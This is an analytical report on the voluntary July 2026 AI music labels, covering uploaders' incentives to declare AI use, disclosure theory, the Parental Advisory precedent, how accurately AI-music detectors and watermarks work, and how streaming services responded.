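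A prejudice would be especially unfair to honest artists, because the penalty falls only on those who declare AI's part in their music. *On the AI Composer Bias in Music Appreciation*, a student thesis, advises artists not to state their AI use "too explicitly", including when AI made only part of a song. If artists followed this advice, it would weaken any scheme that relies on voluntary disclosure.

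The experiments can't show which explanation is right, because both predict that a false AI label will lower the rating of human music. A better test is whether the size of the drop depends on what AI did. Listeners who care about human expression should mind an AI lead singer much more than an AI string part behind a human one. If they mind both equally, they are probably reacting to the word "AI".

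### Does "AI-Assisted" carry the same penalty?

No study appears to have tested the two July labels. Nearly all the experiments on labels compared AI music with human music and included nothing in between. *Human–AI emotional resonance in generative music*, a review from August 2026, warns against treating fully automated, AI-assisted and jointly created music as interchangeable, so the results for AI-generated music can't simply be applied to "AI-Assisted" recordings.

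There is some reason to expect a smaller penalty for the "AI-Assisted" label. Michigan Public reports that people in Luminate's survey viewed music made entirely with AI more negatively than music made partly with it. Listeners who know the label's definition will also know that people performed the lead vocal and main instruments.

But listeners who overlook the small difference between the two icons may react the same way to both. A singer who used AI for one backing harmony could then lose as much goodwill as someone who generated a whole song from a prompt.

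Researchers could check this fairly easily by playing the same recording to separate groups and showing them "AI-Generated", "AI-Assisted" or no icon. They would test both the icons alone and the full names. Another group would see no icon but learn that the service labels AI music, which would measure the effect on trust. Each group would need about 560 people to give an 80% chance of detecting a penalty as small as the one Wu and Holmes found, and more than 2,200 to detect a difference half that size between the penalties for the two labels.

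## The limits of voluntary self-disclosure

A recording can carry one of the July 2026 labels only if the people who made or supplied it choose to declare their use of AI. IFPI and its partners mentioned no audit of these declarations, no penalty for a false or missing one, and no procedure for appealing a label. None of the eight organisations appears to have published any of these by early December 2026. ARIA hears appeals, but only about which recordings can enter the Australian charts.

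Listeners see a label only if the artist discloses the use of AI, the distributor asks about it, and the streaming service displays the answer. Three days after the announcement, no major streaming service had said it would adopt the labels, according to Hypebot's *New AI Labeling Standard for Music Draws Support — and Hesitation* (2026). If artists declared 80% of AI tracks, distributors passed on 80% of those declarations, and services displayed 80% of what they received, only about half of AI tracks would be labeled (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51).

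### How many AI tracks would stay unlabelled

The table is based on 1,000 new tracks, of which 440 are fully AI-generated, as on Deezer in April 2026. It shows what would remain unlabeled at different disclosure rates if every declaration were displayed.

| AI tracks declared | AI tracks without a label | All tracks without a label | AI share of unlabelled tracks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 440 | 1,000 | 44% |
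| 30% | 308 | 868 | 35% |
| 80% | 88 | 648 | 14% |
| 95% | 22 | 582 | 4% |

This assumes that nobody labels a human-made track as AI by mistake. It also assumes that the other 560 tracks need no label, but some probably do because they have an AI singer or an AI backing harmony.

The first declarations do little to reduce the AI share of unlabelled tracks. If suppliers declare 30% of AI tracks, that share falls only from 44% to 35%. They would have to declare about 86% to bring it below 10%, and nearly 99% to bring it below 1%. The scheme therefore depends most on the last uploaders to declare, who probably have the strongest reasons not to.

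AI music's share of unlabelled tracks is far lower when counted by plays, because listeners play so little of it. If AI music receives 10 of every 1,000 plays, and 3 of those go to labelled tracks, then 7 of the 997 plays of unlabelled tracks, or 0.7%, are of AI music. If AI music received 3% of plays, the top of Deezer's range, the figure would be about 2%. What an ordinary listener hears is closer to the 0.7% than to the 35% that matters to a playlist editor reviewing the day's new releases.

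In December 2026 the Guardian obtained an internal report from one of the three major record companies about AI tracks with millions of plays and no AI label. *Leaked Label Report Exposes Unlabeled AI Music on Streamers* (Houghton, 2026) reports that the problem affected Spotify, Apple Music, YouTube, Deezer and Tidal. A release by an AI act such as Sienna Rose or Enlly Blue could be labeled on one service but not on another.

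The leaked report concerns the services' own labels, not the July ones, and Houghton doesn't say what share of AI tracks lacked one. But the record company rated Deezer the most consistent, and Deezer uses its own software instead of asking uploaders. Ed Newton-Rex, a copyright campaigner and former technology executive, told the Guardian that the services were "very permissive" and depended too much on uploaders to declare AI. Apple still wanted suppliers to declare AI even after somebody else had spotted it. According to Houghton, Apple said it was asking the suppliers of the flagged tracks to review them and add the tags.

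### What a declaration costs

Calling a track "AI-Generated" may soon mean giving up money. Some services now pay less for wholly AI music, or nothing:

- YouTube is removing fully AI tracks from its subscription payouts, as Diab (2026), in *How we're protecting and rewarding artists as AI changes music*, announced on 4 December. The tracks keep their advertising revenue, according to Constantin (2026), in *YouTube says AI music was ‘pulling money away from human artists’*.
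- Tidal has taken the tracks it detects as wholly AI-generated out of its royalty pool, and will reject and remove such tracks from 9 December, according to Telecompaper's *Tidal bans music track submissions generated entirely by AI* (2026).

Disclosure also carries a legal risk. Venable (2026) notes that US copyright can protect what a human contributed to a work containing AI material, but not purely AI-generated material. A recording labeled "AI-Generated" may still have copyright protection, for instance if a human band plays on it, but the label gives anyone who wants to copy the track a reason to check.

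Spotify excludes "AI Personas" from recommendations, but this shouldn't affect a human singer who declares AI drums in the credits. NPR's *Spotify will now label AI creators posing as human artists* (2026) quotes Spotify as saying that the "AI Persona" badge is about the artist's public identity, "not about how the music was made".

All of these measures target wholly AI music or invented artists, and ARIA admits "AI-Assisted" recordings to its charts. An uploader who is willing to declare some AI use therefore has a good reason to choose the milder label. The July guidelines don't define "key" or "primary", so that choice would often be hard to prove wrong. Among working musicians, understating AI use in this way is probably at least as common as not declaring it at all.

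Whether silence pays depends on the chance of exposure. Let *L* be what an uploader loses by declaring, *p* the chance that someone identifies the track anyway, and *F* any extra penalty for having hidden the AI. Silence then costs *p*(*L* + *F*) on average, and declaring is the cheaper choice only if

*F* > *L*(1 − *p*) / *p*.

If declaring AI use would cost an uploader $100, and staying silent carries a 20% chance of being exposed and losing that $100 anyway, the penalty for exposure has to exceed $400 to make declaring cheaper. The July scheme has no penalty, so staying silent is cheaper unless exposure is certain. This calculation leaves out reputation, which matters a great deal to some uploaders and not at all to others.

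### Three kinds of uploader

Established artists have the most to lose if their undisclosed use of AI is exposed. Session musicians, engineers and managers may all know how an artist made a recording, and fans who feel deceived can stop buying tickets. Disclosing early lets artists explain their choice, which is the purpose Harvey Mason jr. of the Recording Academy has in mind for labels. But artists have less reason to disclose small uses. If a song has one AI-generated backing harmony, hardly anyone will find out, and the artist may worry that a label will make fans think less of the whole song.

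An artist can also delay declaring AI use, because the July guidelines set no deadline. Smithsonian magazine reported that the "Like a Prayer" cover had drawn more than 35 million streams on Spotify while Australian musicians and producers were still wondering whether AI had made it. Its producer declared the AI vocals and drums in an updated description. An artist loses much less by declaring AI use after a track has become popular than by declaring it on release day.

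A hobbyist who makes songs with Suno and shares them with friends has very little money at stake, since 1,000 plays earn about $8.50. Some hobbyists are proud of using the tool and will say so. Others may not realise that they need to, especially if they wrote the lyrics and think of the song as their own. A clear question on the distributor's form would probably prompt most of this group to disclose it.

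By contrast, an operator who uploads 10,000 tracks and uses bots to play each one 1,000 times would earn about $85,000 at the same rate. A label wouldn't reduce the number of bot plays, but it would eliminate the income on a service that doesn't pay for AI music. An operator who is already committing fraud therefore has no reason to disclose the use of AI.

The transparency problem and the fraud problem overlap only partly, though PYMNTS calls them "in practice, the same problem". On a service that still pays for AI music, a fraudster could label every track correctly and still collect the money. Fraud also doesn't require AI music. Smithsonian magazine recounts how somebody copied recordings by the folk duo Makeshift Hammer, slightly changed their speed and put them on Spotify, where they got thousands more streams than the originals. Owen Lyman-Schmidt, one of the duo, blames fake listeners.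 An honest declaration would not have produced an AI label, because the recordings were human performances.

Declaring AI use mostly benefits people other than the person who declares it. Listeners learn that AI was used, and musicians who don't use AI face less suspicion, but the disadvantages fall on the person who made the declaration.

### Why silence doesn't give uploaders away

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of a well-known argument that voluntary disclosure can work. The argument assumes that sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers don't, but that any seller can choose to prove it. The sellers of the best goods will do so to avoid being taken for average. Buyers then expect less of everyone who stayed silent, so the next-best sellers disclose as well, and so on. In the end only the sellers of the worst goods stay silent,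 and buyers can infer the quality of those goods from the lack of disclosure.

Suppose listeners value a wholly human recording at 100, an AI-assisted one at 80 and an AI-generated one at 20, and there are equal numbers of each. If nobody discloses, listeners value every track at the average, about 67. A band that can prove its recording is wholly human gets 100 instead, so it discloses. The remaining tracks then average 50, so artists with AI-assisted recordings disclose too and get 80. Listeners can infer that any track still undisclosed is AI-generated and worth 20.

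This process can't begin under the July labels because they include no icon for human-made music. The human band stays in the unlabelled group with every undeclared AI track. An uploader of AI-generated music gets 20 by declaring it and the group's average, which is always higher, by staying silent.

Whether the AI-assisted artist gains by declaring depends on how suspicious listeners are of unlabelled tracks. If a share *s* of these tracks is AI-generated and the rest are human, listeners value an unlabelled track at 100 − 80*s*. Declaring is better only if this is below 80, so *s* has to be above 25%. Among new uploads, *s* is 35% if 30% of AI tracks are declared, and the artist gains by declaring. But among the tracks people actually play, *s* is around 1%, and the artist gains by not declaring. The values are invented, but for any values in the same order, the "AI-Assisted" label becomes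 attractive only once listeners are fairly distrustful of unlabelled music.

The argument has other conditions, and several of them fail here:

- **Sellers can't lie.** In the theory they can stay silent, but whatever they disclose is true. Nobody checks a declaration under the July scheme.
- **Sellers know the facts.** The person filling in the release form sometimes doesn't.
- **Buyers know that the seller had a chance to disclose.** Most recordings are older than the labels, and some distributors don't ask about AI.
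- **Buyers notice silence.** Someone playing music while cooking won't think about a missing icon.
- **Sellers care what buyers think.** A fraudster whose listeners are bots does not.

Even in better conditions, buyers often don't penalize sellers who fail to disclose. In a 2000 paper, the economist Alan Mathios found that before the United States made nutrition labels compulsory, low-fat salad dressings had them and most high-fat ones didn't, much as the theory predicts. But sales of the fattiest dressings fell once labels became compulsory, so shoppers had not fully worked out what a missing label meant. In a laboratory experiment published in 2021, Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin also found that people were not suspicious enough when a partner gave them no information.

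A label for human-made recordings would supply the missing first step. A service could base one on the DDEX value "None", and IMPALA's proposed provenance system would go further. Both would need some form of checking, because someone could just as easily enter "None" for a recording made with AI.

### The Parental Advisory precedent

The music industry has run a voluntary label before. In 1985 a group of politically connected women in Washington, including Tipper Gore, the wife of then-Senator Al Gore, founded the Parents Music Resource Center to campaign against sex, violence and drugs in song lyrics. They wanted record companies to rate albums by content, for example with a "V" for violence. The musicians Frank Zappa, John Denver and Dee Snider spoke against these demands at a Senate hearing that September.

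In November the RIAA agreed to a milder system in which participating companies would either put a warning about explicit lyrics on an album or print the lyrics on its sleeve. The warnings varied in wording and size, and some were easy to miss. By 1990 legislators in more than a dozen states had proposed making warnings compulsory. The RIAA introduced a standard black-and-white logo that year, and many of the legislators dropped their bills.

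Record companies and their artists decide which recordings get the logo, with no outside board involved. The companies had commercial reasons not to use it, since some shops refused to sell labelled albums to children and Walmart refused to stock them at all. But a law would have been worse for the companies, and a shop that sold an explicit album without a warning could expect complaints from parents. Many companies also released an edited version for the stricter shops.

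Much of this resembles the July scheme. A trade body designed the label, the companies that apply it can lose sales by doing so, the definition leaves room for judgement, and governments are considering rules of their own. HAVEN's second version of "I Run", which has a human vocal in place of the converted one, is comparable to the edited album.

The most important difference between AI labels and parental advisory labels is that anyone can hear a swear word. A parent or a shop could play an unlabelled album and discover the omission, so companies had a reason to be accurate even without an official penalty. The same is true of the "explicit" marker on streaming services, which suppliers also declare themselves. AI use is often inaudible, and a listener who suspects it usually cannot prove it.

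The suppliers have also changed since 1985, when a fairly small number of companies released most of the records on sale in American shops and senators could summon their representatives to a hearing. Today anyone can upload a track through a distributor under an invented name. Pressure on the RIAA's members would do little to change what those uploaders declare.

### The case for starting with a voluntary scheme

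A voluntary label can still be useful as a shared definition. ARIA turned the July definitions into a chart rule in less than seven weeks, and it would have needed much longer to negotiate its own with the record companies. But Apple plans a single "Made With AI" label that won't separate the two July categories (Alston, 2026, *Apple Music Introducing 'Made With AI' Labels for AI-Generated Tracks*).

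Record companies can also make disclosure compulsory for their own artists. A recording contract could require the artist and producers to declare AI use, keep session files and repay the company's losses if a declaration is false. Bloomberg Government advises artists to include terms on labelling and audit-ready records in agreements about how others may use their work, and a company could ask the same of its artists. None of the eight organisations has announced that its members will do this.

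Contracts of this kind would make the labels more reliable on major-label releases, where listeners probably need them least. The contracts wouldn't bind an anonymous uploader without a record company. The uploader's distributor could impose the same terms, but it would risk losing the customer.

A streaming service can avoid that problem by setting one rule for all its suppliers, as Apple is doing with its compulsory AI tags. Apple still relies on suppliers to declare AI use because, as it told them, they are "best positioned to know how their content was created". But under a compulsory scheme, unlike a voluntary one, leaving the tag off an AI track breaks the rules, so the service can punish the supplier if it finds out.

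## Identifying AI music without asking the artist

A streaming service could use two kinds of technology to identify AI-made tracks, even if the supplier didn't declare them. Detection software analyses the audio for traces that AI generators leave by accident. Watermarks and fingerprints work only if the company behind the generator marks its output or keeps a record of it.

### The traces that generators leave

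*AI-Generated Music Detection and its Challenges* (Afchar, Meseguer-Brocal and Hennequin, 2025) describes most AI music generators as having two parts. One composes the music in a heavily compressed form, and the other, the decoder, expands it into a sound wave. The researchers, who work at Deezer, looked for traces of the decoder because it leaves them in every style of music.

A decoder expands the compressed signal in several steps, each time inserting zeros between the existing values and then smoothing the result. *A Fourier Explanation of AI-music Artifacts* (2025), also from Deezer's research team, proves that inserting the zeros repeats the signal's spectrum (the strength of the sound at each frequency) further up the frequency range. The compressed signal usually has a strong peak at zero frequency, so the repeats leave a row of small, evenly spaced peaks in the finished track. The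 smoothing is normally too coarse to remove them.

Encodec, an open-source decoder, expands the signal by factors of 8, 5, 4 and 2, so each compressed value becomes 320 audio samples. Audio at 48,000 samples a second therefore comes from 150 compressed values a second, and the theory predicts peaks at every multiple of 150 hertz. Counting the one at zero, that makes 161 peaks up to 24,000 hertz, the highest frequency such a file can hold.

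The positions of the peaks depend on the decoder's design, not on the music used to train it. The researchers trained another decoder, DAC, four times on three music collections, and the peaks appeared at the same frequencies each time. Different designs leave different patterns, and Deezer says its tool can therefore also identify which AI model made a track.

### How a classifier learns to find them

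A classifier trained on ordinary human recordings and AI songs could learn to separate them by differences unrelated to AI. If the human collection contained more classical music, for example, the classifier might learn to recognise classical music. Afchar and colleagues avoided this by passing 25,000 human recordings through several decoders. Each copy had the same music and file quality as its original, so only the decoder's traces could distinguish them.

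Afchar and colleagues' classifier distinguished originals from copies with 99.8% accuracy. It also recognised 99.9% of 2,500 short extracts from MusicGen, a complete generator whose songs were not in the classifier's training data.

The method in *A Fourier Explanation of AI-music Artifacts* is simpler. It averages the spectrum over a whole track, which blurs the melody but leaves the peaks, then weights each frequency. It correctly classified 99.97% of human tracks and every track from the versions of Suno and Udio it had trained on. But it detected only about 40% of tracks from another version of Udio. The researchers suspect that Udio had changed its decoder.

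Accuracy can also fall when someone alters the audio after it was generated. Afchar and colleagues could restore high accuracy by training the classifier on altered examples or on a new decoder, but they warn that there will always be a case it was not trained on. They compare a detector to antivirus software, which needs regular updates. A service that relies on detection will therefore probably miss more AI tracks in the weeks after a new generator appears.

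### How often detectors are wrong

Deezer says its tool misses about 2 in every 1,000 AI tracks and wrongly flags fewer than 1 in every 10,000 human ones. It reduces errors further by judging whole albums instead of single tracks.

The best outside evidence on detectors in general is *MUSEBENCH* (Liu, Meerza and colleagues, 2026), which tested 11 of them on music from ten generators. In the main test, the human tracks came from the same collections as the training data. A further test used 8,672 tracks uploaded to the Free Music Archive before 2010, when today's AI music tools did not exist. The table gives the results for five detectors.

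| Detector | AI tracks missed | Human tracks wrongly flagged, main test | Human tracks wrongly flagged, unfamiliar collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deezer's published method | 2.8% | 2.0% | 5.6% |
| AST, a neural network | 0.0% | 0.0% | 20.2% |
| ResNet18, a neural network | 0.0% | 0.0% | 71.6% |
| Ircam Amplify, a commercial service | 28.9% | 9.0% | Not tested |
| Resemble AI, a commercial service | 35.3% | 70.8% | Not tested |

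ResNet18 made almost no mistakes in the main test but wrongly flagged nearly three-quarters of the unfamiliar human recordings as AI. It had probably learned the sound of its training collections as well as the sound of AI. A detector's near-perfect score on one collection is therefore weak evidence of how well it will classify the music that a streaming service receives.

Deezer's published method did much better on the unfamiliar recordings, but Liu and colleagues caution that this may be because it tends to label tracks as human-made. When they left a generator out of its training, it missed 2% of Suno's tracks, 61% of Udio's and more than 90% of those from three other tools.

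These figures don't contradict Deezer's own, because the published method is not the full system Deezer runs. Liu and colleagues also used ten-second extracts, which disadvantages a method that averages over whole tracks. *ArtifactBench* (2026) notes that detectors' advertised accuracies aren't comparable, because detectors differ in their training data, the length of audio they analyse and how they turn scores into verdicts. Still, no outside test of Deezer's working system appears to have confirmed its reported rate of 1 in 10,000.

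### What small error rates mean for musicians

In April 2026, Deezer reported receiving 75,000 AI tracks a day, or 44% of deliveries, which leaves about 95,000 other tracks a day. Assuming people made all of those, the table shows how many a detector would wrongly flag at different error rates.

| Human tracks wrongly flagged | Per day | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6% (published method, unfamiliar music) | 5,320 | 1.9 million |
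| 1% | 950 | 347,000 |
| 0.1% | 95 | 35,000 |
| 0.01% (the limit Deezer states) | Just under 10 | 3,500 |

If a detector caught every AI track and wrongly flagged 1% of human recordings, 98.7% of its flags would be correct (75,000 out of 75,950). It would still put a false tag on 950 human recordings a day.

The mistakes would probably affect some musicians more than others. Rigaud, Meseguer-Brocal and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of AI-generated stems within hybrid human-AI music*, point out that software for separating voices from instruments can contain the same kind of expanding layers as a generator's decoder, and may leave similar traces. They saw no sign that this affected their own results. But a detector could in principle flag a restored recording such as the Beatles' "Now and Then", which needs neither July label, and could repeatedly flag a producer who regularly uses such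 software.

A service can reduce false flags by demanding stronger evidence, but more AI tracks then get through. *Assessing AI-generated music detection in real-world broadcast monitoring* (2026) adjusted each of five detectors until it flagged none of 5,000 older human recordings, and counted a track as AI only if all five agreed. A single detector that makes no errors on 5,000 tracks could still have a true false-flag rate of up to about 0.06%, or 57 tracks a day at Deezer's volume. Requiring agreement lowers this rate further, unless the detectors tend to make the same mistakes.

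No threshold eliminates all errors, so musicians need a way to appeal. Afchar and colleagues note that students wrongly accused of cheating because of AI text checkers had great trouble proving their good faith. Musicians could easily face the same problem, because reviewers can't reliably tell by listening whether a recording is AI-generated. Someone with the authority to overturn the software's result would have to examine evidence such as session files, unused takes and dated demos.

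Rigaud and colleagues also call for a right of recourse, especially where a flag could cost artists money. Appeals need to be quick, because a new single that spends its first month outside recommendations may never recover. A service could limit the damage by holding back royalties during an appeal and paying them if the artist wins.

### Why mixed recordings are harder

Detection works best on tracks made entirely by a generator, because every sound in them has passed through the generator's decoder, which leaves traces. In a recording that combines generated and human parts, the human parts can mask those traces.

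Rigaud and colleagues, who also work at Deezer, measured this with 150 songds for which they had separate recordings of the vocals and the accompaniment. They simulated AI-generated parts by passing one, both or neither of the recordings through Encodec, then mixed the two back together. An ordinary detector correctly classified every mix in which both parts were human or both were processed. With the vocals and accompaniment at their original levels, it classified 99% of the mixes in which only the accompaniment was processed as fully AI-generated, but only 55% of those in which only the vocals were. The difference is probably due to drums and cymbals, which are strong in the high frequencies that the detector checks for peaks.

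Both kinds of mix call for the "AI-Generated" label. The detector would have pointed to that label for nearly all the mixes with human singers and AI backing, but it would have missed almost half of those with AI singers and human backing.

Separating the voice from the instruments and testing each one failed because the separation spread the traces across both parts. The detector then classed 95% of the human vocals over AI accompaniment as AI. The researchers' new method instead examines the full mix in two-second pieces and accounts for how loud the voice and the accompaniment are in each. This reduced the error to 26%, which is still far too high for automatic labelling.

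Garcia de la Cruz, López-Ayala and colleagues (2026), in *How Much AI Is in This Track?*, tried to estimate how much of a recording's sound energy comes from AI. They mixed 21,212 versions of 240 songs, using different combinations of human and AI-processed parts. A yes-or-no detector's score typically stayed near 0.05 out of 1 while AI supplied less than half of the energy, and rose to about 0.97 when AI supplied more than 90%. The detector picked up AI drums and guitar fairly well, vocals only partly and bass hardly at all.

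A second model, which the researchers trained on the mixtures, estimated AI's share with an average error of about 8 percentage points, a large improvement. But even a perfect estimate wouldn't determine the July label, because a percentage, like the DDEX value "Partly", doesn't show what the AI did. An AI lead singer might supply 20% of a track's energy and make it "AI-Generated", while AI strings and an AI choir might supply 30% and leave it "AI-Assisted".

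In most "AI-Assisted" recordings, AI probably generated less than half of the sound, so a yes-or-no detector would usually classify them as human. Neither study tested the hardest distinction for the July labels, between an AI lead vocal and an AI backing vocal. Garcia de la Cruz and colleagues caution that results may differ for commercial releases, because their AI parts were human recordings passed through a single decoder without the usual studio processing.

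Deezer's working system has similar limits. Manuel Moussallam, Deezer's head of research, says in TechRadar's *What we're really fighting is people scripting computers* that the system measures the strength of AI traces but can't tell whether they come from the voice or the instruments. He adds that Deezer "can't really say" it detects only fully AI-generated songs. Some tracks in its counts may therefore have a human singer over an AI backing. He also says strong traces are starting to appear in human work as artists adopt AI tools, so this problem is likely to grow.

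### Watermarks and fingerprints

A watermark is an inaudible signal that an AI music tool puts in its output so that software can identify the audio later. The toolmaker has to add the signal to every track and give streaming services a way to read it. *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-generated Audio Content* (Serra, Araz and colleagues, 2026), a study for the European Commission, lists systems from Google, Meta and Sony, among others. According to the study, a stronger watermark survives more processing but is more likely to be audible. The newest systems have no common standard, so a service might need different software to read each toolmaker's mark.

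Fingerprinting software reduces a track to a compact pattern, such as the relative positions of its strongest peaks in time and frequency, and looks for the same pattern in a database of known recordings. It adds nothing to the recording. To identify AI music this way, a toolmaker would have to fingerprint every song its users generate and let services search the database. A match would identify the exact song, which is much better evidence than a classifier's score. A track with no match could be a human recording or the output of a generator whose maker keeps no such database.

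Both methods miss the output of companies that don't take part. Even if the tools behind 90% of AI tracks marked everything they made, and services read every mark correctly, 7,500 of the 75,000 AI tracks that reached Deezer each day in April would have had no mark. EU rules on marking AI output should encourage more toolmakers to take part, but a recording without a watermark or an icon could still be AI-generated.

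Watermarks can carry information, which is an advantage for mixed recordings. A tool that generates backing vocals could in principle record that in its watermark, and a service could then distinguish an "AI-Assisted" track from an "AI-Generated" one without working out AI's role from the sound. Toolmakers would have to agree on what to record, and the watermark would have to remain readable after the producer mixed the vocals with everything else.

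Serra and colleagues conclude that no single method is good enough. They recommend using digitally signed metadata and watermarks together, and detection for audio that has neither.

### What happens to a track after a flag

Three streaming services have announced policies based on detection. Music Business Worldwide reports Qobuz's, from February 2026, and Tidal's, from June.

| Service | What it does with AI-generated tracks | What a false flag would cost a musician |
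|---|---|---|
| Deezer | Tags them and keeps them out of recommendations and editorial playlists | Listeners |
| Qobuz | Tags them, and removes those that impersonate artists or manipulate streams | Reputation |
| Tidal | Tags them and pays no royalties | Income |

Deezer began showing its tags in June 2025. A tag alone doesn't stop royalties, because Deezer withholds payment only for streams it judges fraudulent, whether or not AI made the track. In July 2026, Deezer announced a plan to delete AI tracks that are unplayed or have been used for streaming fraud. The announcement gives the error rates but no procedure for contesting a tag.

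Deezer's system doesn't match the July labels well because it tags albums, while the labels apply to individual recordings. An album with nine songs made by people and one generated with Suno could get a tag that is wrong for most of its tracks, or no tag.

Tidal's policy makes accurate detection more important, particularly once its ban on wholly AI-generated tracks begins on 9 December. If Deezer wrongly flags a musician's recording, people can still find it by searching, but the same mistake on Tidal could get it removed.

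Errors can also spread between companies that use the same detector. Billboard, for instance, uses Deezer's to identify AI-generated songs on its charts. Sharing a detector makes companies' labels more consistent, but a musician might have to contest the same false flag with several companies.

### Using detection to check declarations

Declarations and detection have almost opposite strengths. The people who made a recording can disclose that AI generated one vocal harmony in the second chorus, which no detector can yet identify reliably. An uploader who generated 10,000 songs has good reason not to disclose it, but detectors find those tracks most easily.

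Detection also lowers the penalty that a service needs to make honesty the cheaper choice. If declaring AI use would cost an uploader $100, that penalty depends on how easily a detector can find the AI:

- For a fully AI-generated track, which Deezer says it catches 99.8% of the time, a penalty of about 20 cents is enough.
- For an AI singer with a human band, at the 55% that Rigaud and colleagues measured, it takes about $80.
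- For a single AI backing harmony, if the chance of exposure is 5%, it takes $1,900.

So a service with a good detector hardly needs fines to discourage people from hiding fully generated music. No reasonable fine would stop artists from hiding small uses of AI, so the service has to depend on them to disclose those voluntarily.

A sensible system would ask every supplier whether a recording uses AI, then use detection to decide which answers to query. The service should normally accept a declaration of AI use even if the detector finds nothing, because detectors often miss partial use and few people have a reason to exaggerate their use of AI. If the detector finds strong traces of AI in a track declared free of it, the service should ask the supplier for an explanation before imposing a penalty. It could also reasonably ask who sang and played the leading parts if a track labelled "AI-Assisted"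 shows strong traces.

This arrangement needs a very accurate detector, especially as suppliers declare more of their AI tracks, because false flags then make up a larger share of the service's queries. Suppose the detector catches 99.8% of AI tracks and wrongly flags 1% of human ones. At Deezer's April volumes, if suppliers declare 30% of AI tracks, the service will query about 52,400 undeclared AI tracks and 950 human ones a day, so fewer than 2% of its queries will be mistaken. If suppliers declare 95%, it will query about 3,740 AI tracks and the same 950 human ones, so a fifth of its queries will go to musicians who told the truth. At the error rate Deezer states for its own tool, that share would be about 0.3%.

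## How streaming services, AI companies and artists responded

No streaming service appears to have adopted the July 2026 labels by early December 2026. Several large services instead announced or extended their own labels, which differ in what they mark and in how much AI use triggers them.

### The first replies

The streaming services responded on 10 July through their trade association, DiMA, whose members include Amazon, Apple Music, Feed.fm, Pandora, Qobuz, Spotify, Tidal and YouTube (DiMA, 2026). The eight organisations had asked services to display labels. DiMA's president, Graham Davies, said DiMA was following the announcement "closely" and that information flows best when it travels "the entire path from creator to fan". He asked suppliers for better data but did not mention the icons or the two categories.

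DiMA gave no reason for its caution, but an association can't easily endorse one design when its members are building four others. Apple had its tags, Spotify was testing AI credits, and Qobuz was using detection. Tidal would start showing an "AI" badge on wholly AI-generated tracks five days later, according to The Fader's *Tidal cracked down on AI music. Here’s how other streaming platforms compare* (2026). Davies also asked for "more detailed" metadata, and the July labels contain less detail than the DDEX credits that some distributors already send.

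Suno replied the same day. It told Music Business Worldwide that it supported transparency in general and was investing in watermarking, audio fingerprinting and other tools to help artists disclose AI use. According to Hypebot's summary, Suno wanted artists, rights holders, distributors and platforms to decide together how disclosures should appear. But Suno's own statement said the decision should "ultimately" belong to artists and platforms, which leaves out the record companies that are suing it and whose trade bodies designed the labels.

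That position is compatible with the July scheme, in which artists choose whether to declare their use of AI and services choose whether to show that declaration. It even allows compulsory tags on Apple Music, since Apple is a platform. It conflicts mainly with rules that governments or record companies might impose.

Suno's watermark could matter more than its opinion of the icons if streaming services can read it, because they could then identify Suno's output whatever the uploader declares. If only artists can use it, to prove that they declared their AI use honestly, it won't expose anyone who doesn't disclose. Suno's statement described the tools as a way to "empower artists to disclose", which sounds more like a watermark that only artists could use.

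Deezer, which is not on DiMA's list of members, responded most favourably. Interspace Music's *DiMA, Suno, and Deezer Respond to AI Music Labeling Proposal* quotes a spokesperson who called the steps towards a unified approach "encouraging" and said that Deezer was "ready to support the development of an industry-wide framework". The spokesperson did not commit to using the two icons. Deezer bases its existing tags on its own detector's analysis of the audio, whereas the July labels as announced would require it to rely on uploaders' declarations. A framework that combined declarations with detection would suit Deezer better, and might also attract customers to its detection business.

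### What artists' representatives and commentators said

Music Business Worldwide's report on the first reactions quotes two people who speak for artists, both of whom lead organisations behind the scheme. Harvey Mason jr. of the Recording Academy said the scheme keeps "creativity, authorship, and artistic intent" at the centre of every song. The labels as announced don't do this for authorship, because they don't cover who wrote the song.

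Duncan Crabtree-Ireland of SAG-AFTRA, the performers' union, said performers deserve a market that "recognizes, values, and protects human creativity". The labels could help with recognition, but the union will have to seek protection in other ways.

Hypebot called the proposal one of the industry's "most coordinated efforts yet" to agree on terms for AI recordings. Interspace Music was more concerned about duplication, because Spotify and DDEX were already working on a standard and DDEX was not part of the announcement. Schmahl complained that the labels leave out songwriting, which is a request for wider disclosure rather than an argument against labelling.

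Many artists were already disclosing AI use in another way, through AI credits on Spotify. The company receives tens of thousands of these credits each day and took them as a sign that people are "eager" to explain how they used AI. The number alone doesn't show whether the credits come from established musicians who used AI for one part, hobbyists who generate whole songs and don't mind saying so, or both.

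### Spotify's badge for invented artists

On 11 August 2026 Spotify announced the "AI Persona" badge for artist profiles that do not represent a real person. Artists could declare such a profile from that day, and the badges were due to appear from mid-September. Much of the music on these profiles is probably AI-generated too, but the badge is mainly about whether the artist is human (Carman, 2026, *Spotify asks artists to disclose whether they're humans or AI*).

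Spotify supplements declarations by reviewing profiles for names and images that together present a "photorealistic" AI-generated person. The Next Web's *Spotify will badge AI artist profiles* reports that human reviewers work alongside detection software and start with the profiles that have the largest audiences. If they conclude that an undeclared artist is invented, Spotify applies a slightly different badge, "Likely AI Persona", and notifies the artist, who can confirm the finding or appeal. Spotify also plans to let listeners report profiles.

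The badge appears on the profile, in search results and beside tracks in playlists, where a listener could easily mistake it for a label on the recording.

AI generated the vocals and drums on the "Like a Prayer" cover that reached number two in Australia, so the recording is "AI-Generated" under the July definitions. But its producer, Josh Fawaz, is a real person. If he appears as himself on his profile, the profile should get no badge, and Spotify can keep recommending the track.

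An artist profile can also meet Spotify's description of an AI Persona when its recordings need no July label. This would happen if a producer invented a singer, gave her an AI-generated photograph, and hired a real vocalist and band for every song. By default, Spotify would not recommend the recordings.

| Artist profile | Recording | July 2026 label | Spotify badge | Spotify recommends it by default? |
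|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real producer, shown as himself | AI lead vocal | AI-Generated | None | It can |
| Invented singer with a lifelike photo | Human singer and band | None | AI Persona | No |
| Invented singer with a lifelike photo | Made entirely with Suno | AI-Generated | AI Persona | No |
| Cartoon character | Made entirely with Suno | AI-Generated | Probably none | It can, unless Spotify classes it as spam |

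Houghton (2026) writes in *Spotify Excludes 50M AI Slop Tracks from Recommendations* that Spotify keeps fully synthetic tracks out of editorial playlists. Spotify's announcement applies the exclusion to AI Personas, not to every AI-generated recording. Spotify had also promised in September 2025 that disclosing AI use would not lower a track's ranking. The first row of the table therefore seems right, although Spotify also tries to keep "low-effort content" out of recommendations and could exclude some AI tracks for that reason.

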